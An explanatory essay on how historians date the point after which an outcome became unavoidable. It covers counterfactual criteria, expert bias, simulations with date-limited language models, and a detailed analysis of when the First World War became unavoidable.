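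The fourth column shows the result of step 5. Even if the managers sell new shares in March, the bank fails a quarter of the time, because the bad loans that caused the trouble are still on its books. Political scientists use the term "second-order counterfactual" for this kind of claim, that history would have returned to much the same course after the imagined change.

### Where the rules come from

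The core of the procedure comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Early in the twentieth century, he argued that historians who call something a cause must imagine it absent or different, then use their general knowledge of how people behave to judge what would have followed. He called the result a judgement of "objective possibility". Historians can argue about such a judgement because it depends on evidence about the situation and on rules of experience that they can state.

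One of Weber's examples was the battle of Marathon in 490 BC. If the Persians had won, Greece would probably have come under Persian rule and developed a culture dominated by religion. Another was two shots that soldiers fired in Berlin in March 1848, just before street fighting broke out. Weber thought the city was so tense that some other incident would have started the revolution without them.

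*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a collection of essays that the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin edited in 1996, turns such advice into six criteria:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and which outcome it is supposed to affect.
- Logical consistency: the change must be compatible with the other things the argument assumes. An investigator cannot have the managers sell shares in March and also assume that the stock exchange was closed.
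- Historical consistency: alter as few known facts as possible. This is the minimal-rewrite rule, and it is where step 3 comes from.
- Theoretical consistency: the consequences must agree with well-supported theories.
- Statistical consistency: they must also agree with well-supported statistical patterns, such as how often troubled banks survive after raising capital.
- Projectability: the same reasoning should imply other things that somebody can check.

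The minimal-rewrite rule keeps the test fair by limiting how much an investigator can change. If the investigator imagines the bank with a new chairman, a booming economy and a generous central bank, it can be saved at almost any date, but this shows nothing about what its real managers could have done. The rule is hard to follow exactly, because every change needs a cause of its own, and that cause may have changed other things too. For example, managers bold enough to sell the bank in April might never have made the bad loans.

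The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen write in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) that the rule restricts speculation in two ways. It may limit historians to options that the actors had, considered and narrowly rejected. It also rules out imagined changes so long before the outcome that nobody can assume everything else would have stayed the same. Arithmetic supports the second restriction. If a scenario needs five developments, each with an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. With ten developments, the chance falls to 11%.

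Richard Ned Lebow distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which could have come about through small and realistic changes, from miracle counterfactuals, which could not. Miracle counterfactuals can still help show how much something mattered. The economic historian Robert Fogel, for instance, estimated how large the American economy would have been in 1890 without railways, although nobody could have abolished them. But because nobody could have chosen a miracle, it can't change when we date a point of no return.

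Some plausible counterfactuals don't change when the point of no return occurred, because they depend on events nobody could control. If an army loses a battle because of fog, clear weather is a small and realistic change, but no general could have ordered it. The defeat was therefore not inevitable, but this doesn't mean the general could have prevented it. Similarly, a gambler who has bet on a coin toss can no longer affect the result once the coin is in the air, even though it may still land either way.

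### Options that nobody considered

In *Virtual History* (1997), the historian Niall Ferguson proposed limiting step 2 to alternatives that documents from the time show people considered. People in the past didn't know which of several possible futures would happen, so historians have to take all of those futures seriously to understand their decisions. The rule also stops historians from inventing convenient options and lets them check the records for real ones. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that there may be as much evidence about decisions that people discussed and rejected as about those they made.

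However, Ferguson's rule can date a point of no return too early because it excludes options that nobody noticed. If the bank's managers never thought of selling to the rival, the rule removes that row from the table and the date moves back from April to March, even though managers who thought of the sale in April could still have saved the bank. Similarly, Kasparov had a drawing move against Karpov in 1984 that analysts took about thirty years to confirm. If neither player considered it during the game, the position would count as lost under Ferguson's rule when it was still a draw.

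In the terms of the first section, Ferguson counts an option as available only if the actor knew about it. That standard is sensible for judging whether the managers were negligent but poor for finding out how long banks in that position can be saved, since the next bank's managers may know of options that these managers missed. The strictest version of the minimal-rewrite rule also requires that the option was narrowly rejected, which can only make the date earlier still.

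Lebow objected that Ferguson's rule favours people who left written records, and that it excludes alternatives arising from accident, impulse or oversight. Investigators using the rule can also count too many options if they rely on contemporaries to judge what each option would have led to, as well as to identify the options. The Cuban missile crisis illustrates this risk. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers debated bombing the sites and invading the island, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

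An invasion clearly passes Ferguson's test, because the advisers discussed it at length. But they did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what an invasion would have caused. An investigator who takes the options from documents of the time still has to use everything historians have learned since to work out where each option would have led.

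### Critical junctures

Checking every option in every month would take a long time, so a researcher could start with what political scientists call critical junctures. Many political scientists divide an institution's history into long stable periods and these short unsettled ones, when leaders have more options than usual and their choices have lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome.

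Like a point of no return, a critical juncture exists only in relation to a named outcome. For example, a crisis that reshapes a country's political parties may leave its form of government unchanged. Capoccia and Kelemen also want researchers to say whose choices mattered. In much of Europe, keeping to the right side of the road was a political decision. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice. Economists sometimes imagine a different process, in which drivers on an island come to use one side through many small accidents, such as a dog running into the street.

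To compare rival claims about which juncture was the most important, they suggest a score:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. The score is higher when the juncture raises the probability by more, when it leaves the outcome closer to certain, and when a short juncture has long-lasting effects. Taking the logarithm of the times keeps events from scoring highest merely because they happened long ago.

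Capoccia and Kelemen compare decisions made years before an outcome, which raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with decisions made hours before it, which raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. If the early decisions took one month and came 60 months before the outcome, their score is 0.5/1.51 × 4.09, or about 1.35. If the late ones took one hour and came six hours before, their score is only about 0.09. The formula is meant to make explicit what historians already weigh when they argue over which decision mattered most, though Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect them to calculate such scores.

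The juncture with the highest score may still come long before the point of no return. Suppose the probabilities in this example are the chances of failure under the best option available. The early decisions reduce the chance of success far more than anything later, but still leave it at 40%. If the threshold for the point of no return is an 8% chance of success, the actor passes it only during the last hours, when the best chance falls from 10% to 5%.

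The probabilities in Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, however, measure how likely the outcome was given what people were likely to do, not just if they chose the best option. The first section's pilot had the fuel to turn back but preferred to fly on, so the probability could be 99%. Historians who infer from a high probability that nothing could have been done confuse an unlikely choice with an impossible one.

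Some outcomes have no critical juncture. When a cause builds up slowly, the probability of the outcome rises steadily and no short period stands out. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, although they accept that action just before a tipping point might have prevented it. The six steps still give a date in such cases, but the date depends heavily on the threshold.

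Their most useful advice for dating points of no return is to include near misses, crises in which change was possible but the old order survived. Many researchers overlook these cases because they identify critical junctures by the changes that followed. In an earlier study, Capoccia compared European democracies that broke down between the world wars with others that survived serious crises. Such comparisons can show what might have happened if a government had chosen an option it rejected, because a similar government may have tried it. The comparison is weaker when the crises happened at different times, because later governments may have learned from earlier ones.

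### How experts defend inevitability

People applying these steps bring their own beliefs about how history works. Lebow (2009) recalls in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that he and Richard Herrmann interviewed many of the American, Soviet and European politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also insisted that important steps they had taken part in, such as arms control and German unification, could easily have gone differently without their skill and their relationships with the other side. When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction, the interviewees struggled to resolve it.

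Lebow argues that if major developments were so inevitable, the events leading up to them should not have been so contingent, but this is too strong as a general rule. If there are ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 30% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 97%, even though each route will probably fail. An outcome can therefore be nearly certain even when each step towards it could have gone differently. Lebow's objection still applies to the people he interviewed, because they believed that the Cold War had to end *how* it did, which includes the route.

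Tetlock and Lebow studied such beliefs among professional observers of world politics. Some of these experts explained events by covering laws, general rules that apply to many cases, such as the rule that states join forces against whichever state threatens to dominate them. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have produced a very different outcome, and it threatens anyone who thinks a covering law has already explained what happened. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, describe three lines of defence:

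- The change was not really possible.
- It was possible, but would not have had the claimed effect.
- It would have had that effect for a while, but history would soon have returned to its course.

Lebow's colleagues used similar arguments over coffee. When Lebow suggested that the missile crisis could have led to a superpower war, they replied that the United States was so much stronger, both around Cuba and in nuclear weapons, that Soviet leaders had to give in. They used the third defence for the First World War. They thought that if the assassination at Sarajevo had failed, some other chain of events would have started the war.

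Any of these replies may be correct, and an investigator following steps 3 to 5 considers all three, but people need to apply them evenly. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts were more likely to reject close-call counterfactuals if they were strongly committed to a covering law and preferred clear, final explanations. According to Lebow, people with a strong need for such explanations accept contingency when it helps to explain away an outcome that did not fit their theory. A fair investigator would therefore ask how easily a small change could have upset the outcomes that support their theory, as well as those that contradict it.

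### The missile crisis experiments

The first three defences came from correlational studies, which cannot show whether experts reject alternatives because of their theories or choose those theories because they dislike alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments, the best known of which concerned the missile crisis. They asked experts to work backwards day by day from its peaceful end, drawing one curve for how likely a peaceful ending had been at each point and another for how likely a more violent ending had been. The first curve rises to 100% at the end of the crisis and the second falls to zero.

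These curves require the same kind of judgement as identifying a point of no return, with war as the possibility that disappears. An investigator can choose a threshold, such as a 5% chance of war, and find the day on which the second curve falls below it. The two probabilities should add up to 100% each day, because the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently.

When the experts judged all the violent endings together, their estimates for peace and war added up to close to 100%. The researchers also had experts break the violent endings down by how far the fighting spread, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Psychologists call this unpacking. Added together, the separate estimates made war seem considerably more likely throughout the crisis, and the total for peace and war was well over 100%.

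Suppose an expert puts the chance of peace on a certain day at 80% and the chance of war at 20%. If asked separately about six types of war, the same expert might give each one 8%, since each seems possible once it comes to mind. The six add up to 48%, more than twice the original estimate for war, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the crisis. With the 80% for peace, the total is 128%.

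Tetlock and Lebow's experiments suggest that counterfactuals can help correct hindsight, because many experts could surprise themselves when they worked through particular what-if scenarios. Their theories didn't completely determine their answers. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

Unpacking makes rescues look more likely, so it leads investigators to date the point of no return too late, the opposite of hindsight bias's effect. In the first section's example, the chance of rescue fell by ten percentage points a year. An investigator who overestimated that chance by 28 points, as much as the expert's estimate of war rose, would place the date almost three years too late.

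Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both what made the actual outcome likely and what could have produced a different one, then adjusting the answers until they agree. A simple adjustment is to divide each estimate by the total. In the example, the chance of war becomes 48/128, or 37.5%. The estimates no longer contradict each other, but they may still be biased. If the expert had divided war into twelve types and given each of them 6%, the adjusted figure would have been 47%. It is safer to list the ways the crisis could have ended peacefully in as much detail as the types of war, and to settle both lists before estimating anything.

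### What the sceptics object to

Many historians dislike counterfactuals altogether. Richard Evans, one of the most thorough critics, argues in *Altered Pasts* (2013) that they are often wishful thinking, in which authors rewrite the past to suit their politics. He also argues that these authors usually contradict themselves. They insist that chance and free choice could have changed history at one moment, then describe a single chain of consequences as if nothing after that moment could have gone differently. The result has less to do with evidence as the chain gets longer.

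This is a good objection to stories about what the world would look like a century later if a battle had gone differently. It is a weaker objection to the procedure, in which an analyst judges only whether a named outcome would have happened before a stated time limit and must give a probability for each stage. In the bank example, the analyst doesn't have to describe the next fifty years of banking. Evans accepts that historians can usefully consider the alternatives people faced at the time, as long as they limit the speculation.

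A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can check a counterfactual, so people will choose whichever one supports their theory. In Lebow's Cold War example, supporters of deterrence counted a crisis over Berlin or Taiwan as a success by assuming that the Soviet Union or China would otherwise have attacked. When deterrence failed, as when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, they assumed that more forceful threats would have worked. With these two assumptions, any outcome confirmed the theory.

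But the same example shows how evidence can count against a counterfactual. More forceful threats would have prevented the challenges only if the other side doubted that the United States would act. Documents that came to light at the end of the Cold War showed that Soviet and Chinese leaders had never doubted it. An investigator can make such checks easier by writing down, before searching the archives, which discoveries would count against each step of the argument.

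Historians can't avoid counterfactuals by refusing to discuss alternatives. Lebow points out that saying one thing caused another normally implies that the second would not have happened without the first. A historian who writes that it was already too late in April is also making a counterfactual claim, namely that no option still available would have prevented the outcome.

### Running the past on a computer

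Weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions to see which results hold up across them, and researchers would like to do the same with history. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman wrote a chapter on the idea, "Rerunning History", for the 1996 collection. A simulation can make every assumption explicit and repeat step 5 thousands of times. But its results are only as reliable as its rules, and no one has rules for a government in crisis as reliable as the equations for a braking car.

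Researchers have recently replaced hand-written rules with language models, which play the governments and leaders. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) simulates the two world wars. Its designers first ran the simulation several times under the real historical conditions to see whether the results were credible, and then changed the wars' triggers, the countries' circumstances or how the countries made decisions. They also tested whether the results came from the model's reasoning or from its memory of what had happened.

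*From Script to Stage* (2025) used language models to act out the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. The researchers forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes between American and Soviet forces broke out between 23 and 24 October, and the simulated crisis ended in a limited conflict rather than a full-scale war.

The result is weak evidence about 1962. Giving a president a different character for thirteen days is a much larger change than having the real Kennedy choose an air strike that several advisers recommended. The models were also almost certainly trained on histories of the crisis, many of which argue that a harder line would have led to fighting. We therefore can't tell whether the simulation independently confirmed this argument or only repeated it.

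Economists call it lookahead bias when a model seems to foresee an event because its training texts described it. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern language model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget that the Second World War and the Holocaust followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove such knowledge. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that techniques for editing a model's knowledge mainly affect separate facts, whereas a historical counterfactual would require changing ideas and styles spread throughout the model.

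The alternative is to train a new model only on texts from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys such models and adds others trained on Polish texts from before 1918. It lists Ranke-4B, a family of models from Göttlich's group with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. One of the largest date-limited models, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

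They then used Talkie to score how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were, in bits per byte of text. The score is higher when the model gives the actual words a lower probability. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A description can also score high because it contains names and inventions that did not exist in 1930, so the scores don't directly show which events were hard to foresee. A better test would compare the scores for two possible outcomes of the same crisis, described in equally familiar words.

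Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. An earlier version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) explains how two such leaks happened in the paper's own model, TypewriterLM. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by the year it first appeared, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the filter. As a result, the training data included text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

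They also asked several date-limited models about 1,744 events from before and after their cut-off dates. By the looser of two marking standards, one version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. The 0.6% probably understates how many later events leaked into its training texts, because the model also fails to recall most of what it was supposed to learn. If it recalls leaked events about as often as legitimate ones, its training texts covered roughly 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3). The same rough calculation gives just under 2% for the conversational version of Talkie, which showed knowledge of 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones.

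A model with a cut-off of 1930 also does not reflect the opinions of 1930 alone. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) reports that, before Talkie's release, a historian asked 100 copies of it what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. One reply to another question named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. Most of the training texts are much older than the cut-off date, so Talkie's estimate of how likely a war was would mix the opinions of several generations.

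Res Obscura suggests asking a model whose training data ends in 1911 how likely a world war was. Such a model could serve as the reader described in the previous section, who estimates a risk without knowing the outcome, and researchers could ask it the same question thousands of times. But it would have been trained on published books and newspapers, not secret orders or cabinet papers. Its answers would therefore be evidence about what educated people could have expected, which bears on whether they could have recognized a point of no return rather than on whether it had been crossed.

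The models' dates are also too far apart for most crises. *Wieszcz-XIX* surveys series that have a new model for each year. One such series covers 1999 to 2024 and could show how expectations changed before a recent financial crisis. But the missile crisis lasted thirteen days. A separate model for each day would need enough new text from that day to change its answers, and the most important messages were secret.

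Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, propose a test closer to a counterfactual. Researchers would take a language model with a 1930 cut-off and train two versions of it up to 1950, one on texts that include the Second World War and one on texts without it. People could question both versions, and the researchers could see whether this changed people's opinion of what had been inevitable. Yakura and colleagues stress that neither version would represent a possible history. Nearly everything written in those years refers to the war, so filtering out those texts would leave too little to train on. Somebody would have to write the literature of a peaceful 1940s, and would first have to decide what would have happened without the war.

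## When the First World War became unavoidable

Historians have asked whether anyone could have prevented the First World War, and they have asked this about few other events as often. They have extensive records from all the governments involved and agree on most of what those governments did. Yet some think the war was unavoidable years before it began, while others think it could still have been prevented in the last days of July 1914.

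In 1914 Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with France. Britain had looser agreements with France and Russia. Serbia, a small state on Austria-Hungary's southern border, relied on Russian protection and hoped to gain the Austro-Hungarian lands where many Serbs lived.

| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shoots Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
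| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia (the "blank cheque") |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands |
| 26 July | Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposes a conference of four powers, which Germany and Austria-Hungary refuse |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and Grey warns Germany that Britain may fight |
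| 30 July | Tsar Nicholas II orders general mobilisation for the next day |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and moving the army to the frontier by rail. It usually left some time for talks, but not in Germany. Under the Schlieffen Plan, German troops had to enter Belgium on the third day of mobilisation, so that they could defeat France before turning on Russia.

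In a chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes four possible outcomes of the crisis: a settlement in which Serbia gave way on most points, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that drew in Germany, Russia and France, and a world war that Britain joined as well. Every government preferred the settlement to the world war. But in Levy's view Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted a local war most of all, and Russia preferred even a world war, with Britain on its side, to a local war that crushed Serbia. Nobody could change these preferences in a month, so preventing a wider war required changing what a government expected to happen, for example by convincing German leaders that a local war would not stay local.

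### Dates before the crisis

The earliest proposed dates are based on the structure of European politics. The historian F. H. Hinsley wrote that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, some other crisis soon would have. William Thompson gives a reason in his chapter of the same collection. France and Germany were rivals over Alsace-Lorraine, Austria-Hungary and Russia over south-eastern Europe, and Britain and Germany at sea. As the powers lined up in two blocs, a conflict in one rivalry became more likely to spread to the others.

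Those who argue that war became unavoidable early deny that the powers could have kept settling crises by negotiation. Critics point out that the powers had settled several between 1905 and 1913. This is evidence against an early date, but each settlement made the next one harder. After Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, for instance, Russia had to back down in 1909, and its leaders resolved never to do so again.

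The structural argument often includes no date by which war had to start. A contributor to Perspectives on History (2015) remembers a professor who dismissed the question of what would have happened if Princip had failed, because war would have come "sooner or later". Twenty more years of peace would not have proved the professor wrong. Thompson claims only that something else "might have (not would have)" led to the same outcome, which is easier to accept but does not make the war unavoidable.

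The German historian Fritz Fischer and his followers drew attention to a much more exact date, 8 December 1912. In two books published in the 1960s, Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a continental war, both to make their country a world power and to quiet opposition at home. The books started a bitter public dispute in West Germany, where most historians had taught that the powers slid into war together. Part of the dispute concerned a meeting held on that day. The German ambassador in London had reported that Britain would not let Germany crush France, and Kaiser Wilhelm II called in Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, and three admirals. Moltke wanted war, the sooner the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half, partly so that the navy could finish widening the Kiel canal, which it did in June 1914.

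The evidence doesn't fit well with the view that this "war council" decided on war, a decision that would have left later mediation little chance. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not attend, and one of the admirals wrote in his diary that the meeting had achieved almost nothing. Two months later, according to Lebow's chapter in the collection, Moltke advised Austria-Hungary against attacking Serbia because the German people would not support a war that their ally had provoked. Germany also held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. In *The Origins of the First World War*, William Mulligan also plays down the influence of the German "war party".

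Even if Fischer is right about what German leaders wanted, December 1912 could still be the wrong date. Levy compares the main schools by how they think Germany ranked the four outcomes. Fischer's school ranks a continental war first, Levy ranks a local war first, and writers who consider the war an accident rank a settlement above a continental war. All of them rank a world war last. If German leaders had been certain that Britain would fight, they would have expected any continental war to become a world war. Even the Germany that Fischer describes should then have preferred a local war or a settlement, so Britain still had an option after December 1912. This reasoning is weakest for the army, since Moltke expected Britain to fight and was willing to go ahead anyway. But the generals had limited influence on German foreign policy until 30 July.

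### From the blank cheque to the ultimatum

On 5 July 1914 an Austro-Hungarian envoy asked the Kaiser for support, and by the next day Germany had promised it. Levy considers this promise necessary for any war that summer, because Austria-Hungary would not have risked fighting Russia alone. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote a three-volume history of the crisis, thought that not even the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff would have gone ahead without German approval.

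Germany's "blank cheque" to Austria-Hungary on 5 July 1914 was a decisive step towards war, but it was still reversible. Germany could have prevented the war by refusing to help that day, and it could still have changed its mind on 20 July, before Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum. People who date the war's inevitability to the blank cheque therefore place it too early.

The ultimatum of 23 July is a better candidate for the point of no return, at least for the local war. Austro-Hungarian leaders wrote it so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia accepted most of it but evaded the demand that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the inquiry into the murder, because its prime minister knew what such an inquiry could uncover. Levy thinks that no Serbian government could have survived accepting every demand, and that Austria-Hungary might still have found another excuse for war. If so,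 Serbia had no workable option left when the ultimatum arrived.

The other powers did. When the Kaiser read Serbia's reply, he concluded that "every cause for war has vanished".

### A British warning and a halt in Belgrade

German leaders had based their policy on the belief that Britain would stay out, or at least come in too late to save France. On 29 July Grey told the German ambassador that Britain could not stand aside from a continental war involving France. At about 3 a.m. the next day, Bethmann sent telegrams urging Austria-Hungary to accept mediation and warning that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war. Albertini concluded that if Grey had spoken this way by the afternoon of 27 July, Germany would very likely have stopped Austria-Hungary from declaring war, at least for the time being.

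Critics of this date doubt that Grey could have warned Germany earlier. On 27 July five ministers threatened to resign if Britain decided to fight for France, and Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, later wrote that a formal ultimatum would have broken up the cabinet. But the warning of 29 July was informal, and Grey gave it without the cabinet's approval, so he could have given it two days earlier. Grey also feared that a promise to fight would encourage Russia to take more risks. Levy finds it hard to say that Grey should have known Germany needed restraining more than Russia. This is a good defence of Grey's judgement, but it does not show that he was unable to give the warning earlier.

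Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia on 28 July made it harder for its government to turn back, but the Kaiser and Grey each proposed limiting the war. Austro-Hungarian troops would occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. The powers had some time for this, since the main invasion could not start until 12 August. But Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, objected that a temporary occupation would leave the Serbian army intact and lead to another crisis in two or three years.

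Only strong German pressure could have changed Berchtold's mind, and Germany never applied it. Bethmann held back the Kaiser's proposal for twelve hours, removed the remark that war was no longer necessary, and told the ambassador in Vienna not to seem to be restraining Austria-Hungary. Even after Bethmann began to press for restraint, Moltke was urging the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff to mobilise, prompting the complaint in Vienna, "Who actually rules in Berlin, Bethmann or Moltke?" The historian David Kaiser argues that Austria-Hungary could not have resisted united pressure. The plan's failure is weak evidence against this, because the pressure behind it was half-hearted.

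### Russian general mobilisation

Bethmann refused to mobilise for as long as he could, because he wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. He gave in at noon on 31 July, when news of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin. Levy concludes that a continental war was then inevitable and a world war almost certain.

The historian L. C. F. Turner argued that Russia could have waited. Once Austria-Hungary had sent its reserve divisions to Serbia, it could not easily bring them back to face Russia, so each day of delay would have improved Russia's position. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had originally planned to wait until Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia, but neither he nor the generals understood that waiting would help Russia.

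Levy points out that without Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July, Grey might not have warned Germany that day, and without the warning Germany would not have tried to restrain Austria-Hungary. A historian who imagines a more patient Russia therefore cannot assume the rest of the week would have gone the same way.

### Clark, Schroeder and Lebow

In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark shifts the focus away from Germany. He treats the war as the joint result of decisions in all the capitals, made by leaders who shared a political culture and often misread one another, and he declines to blame any single government. Dividing responsibility this way tends to move the date when war became unavoidable later, because if several governments could each have stopped the war, it was avoidable until the last of them lost the ability to do so.

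Paul Schroeder also spread the responsibility widely but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Prudence vs Recklessness* (Schroeder, 2025) compares Germany and Austria-Hungary to losing poker players who believe the game is rigged, kick over the table and draw their pistols. Schroeder accepts that these two powers started the crisis but denies that they had a safer way to protect themselves. Russia was due to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. Austria-Hungary was falling behind in the arms race while Serbia claimed parts of its territory. Germany had restrained its ally from 1910 to 1913, which improved relations with Russia and Britain for a while but left Austria-Hungary weaker and more desperate.

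In Schroeder's view, peace required the great powers to act together to penalise Serbia and restrain its future conduct, so that Austria-Hungary would not feel it had to fight. The powers had once dealt with crises collectively through the Concert of Europe, but for 25 days after the assassination nobody tried to revive it. In his chapter in the 2005 collection, Schroeder accepts that the war remained objectively avoidable until it broke out, but argues that it was unavoidable in practice because the steps needed to prevent it had become unthinkable.

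Calling joint action "unthinkable" goes too far, because the powers' ambassadors had met in London during the Balkan Wars and Grey proposed another such conference on 26 July. Schroeder reasonably replies that a conference would have helped only if Russia had let it impose serious penalties on Serbia, which Russia was determined to prevent. That reply concerns what particular governments would have accepted, which historians can check against the archives more easily than what was thinkable.

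Richard Ned Lebow thinks chance played a much larger part. He traces the war to three largely separate developments: Germany's fear of having to fight on two fronts, Austria-Hungary's fear of losing control in the Balkans, and Russia's determination not to back down again. All three became acute at about the same time, and he argues that a difference of as little as two years in their timing could have prevented the war.

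The assassination nearly failed. Another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that morning and missed, and members of the archduke's party urged him to leave the city at once. He stayed, and his car stopped in front of Princip only because the driver ahead had taken a wrong turn. His death also removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna. Times Higher Education's review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* objects that chance may decide one person's fate, but had far less to do with Europe's rush into war.

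Lebow estimates that without a war in 1914, Europe would have had at least an even chance of staying at peace for the next decade. Levy disagrees, although the two accept much the same facts. Both think that by 1917 Germany could no longer have hoped to defeat France and Russia one after the other. Lebow infers that Germany's leaders would have become more cautious. Levy replies that those leaders could see their chance of winning would run out and would have found an excuse to fight before it did.

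In 1905 and 1909, German leaders had passed up better chances of winning a war. This supports Lebow's argument, but the deadline was further away then. Lebow also argues that Bethmann would not have gone to war without the support of the Social Democrats, the largest party on the left, and could get their support only if Russia seemed to be the attacker. A crisis that met this condition might not have occurred before the deadline.

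*An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007) brings together historians who question whether war was likely at all. NWWFA's review, also called *An Improbable War*, describes their basic premise as the view that the war should not have happened. One chapter covers how common it was before 1914 to call a great war improbable, and another covers how periods of détente affected the powers. Lebow notes that many military leaders at the time expected a European war, while many diplomats and businessmen thought trade was making one less likely, and that books on both sides became best-sellers. If the war was improbable in June, the alliances had not already made it unavoidable, but it could still have become unavoidable within a few days in late July.

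### How the date moves

Some of the disagreement is about facts, chiefly over what made Bethmann change course on the night of 29–30 July. Levy thinks it was Grey's warning. Marc Trachtenberg thinks it was the news that Russia was about to mobilise part of its army, and Dale Copeland thinks Bethmann wanted war throughout and was only pretending to seek peace. Levy relies on the order and wording of the telegrams. When Bethmann first mentioned the Russian mobilisation to Vienna, he called it "far from meaning war", and his tone changed sharply only when he mentioned Britain. If Trachtenberg is right, an earlier British warning might have achieved little. If Copeland is right, Germany's last-minute pleas are not evidence that its leaders would have accepted a peaceful way out.

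Historians also disagree about whether Austria-Hungary could have occupied Belgrade without invading the rest of Serbia. Some say the army had no plan for such a limited operation. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Serbia had decided not to defend the city, in which case the army could have taken it without much disruption to its other plans.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the historians are answering different questions. The table uses a threshold of roughly one chance in three, but the historians rarely give figures, so its dates are approximate.

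| Outcome to prevent | Actor | What counts as available | Last option | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general war | The great powers together | Steps their leaders would seriously consider | A joint settlement that satisfies Austria-Hungary | Before 28 June 1914 |
| A general war | The great powers together | Anything physically possible | The same settlement | 1 August |
| War in the summer of 1914 | The archduke and his hosts | Known to them | Leaving Sarajevo after the bomb | 28 June |
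| A local war | Serbia | Politically feasible | None by the time of the ultimatum | Before 23 July |
| A local war | Britain | Politically feasible | An informal warning to Germany | 27 July |
| A continental war | Germany | Politically feasible | Forcing its ally to halt in Belgrade | 30 July |
| A continental war | Russia | Physically possible | Delaying general mobilisation | 30 July |
| Early British entry | Germany | Compatible with the army's existing plan | Not mobilising | 1 August |
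| Early British entry | Germany | Physically possible | Staying out of Belgium | 3 August |

In the first two rows, changing only the standard of availability moves Schroeder's date by more than a month. The last two rows reflect an episode on 1 August, when the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser announced that the whole army would march east instead, and he held to this over Moltke's objections until the mistake came to light. He was therefore willing to give up the attack through Belgium at the last minute, although the army had no plan ready for doing so.

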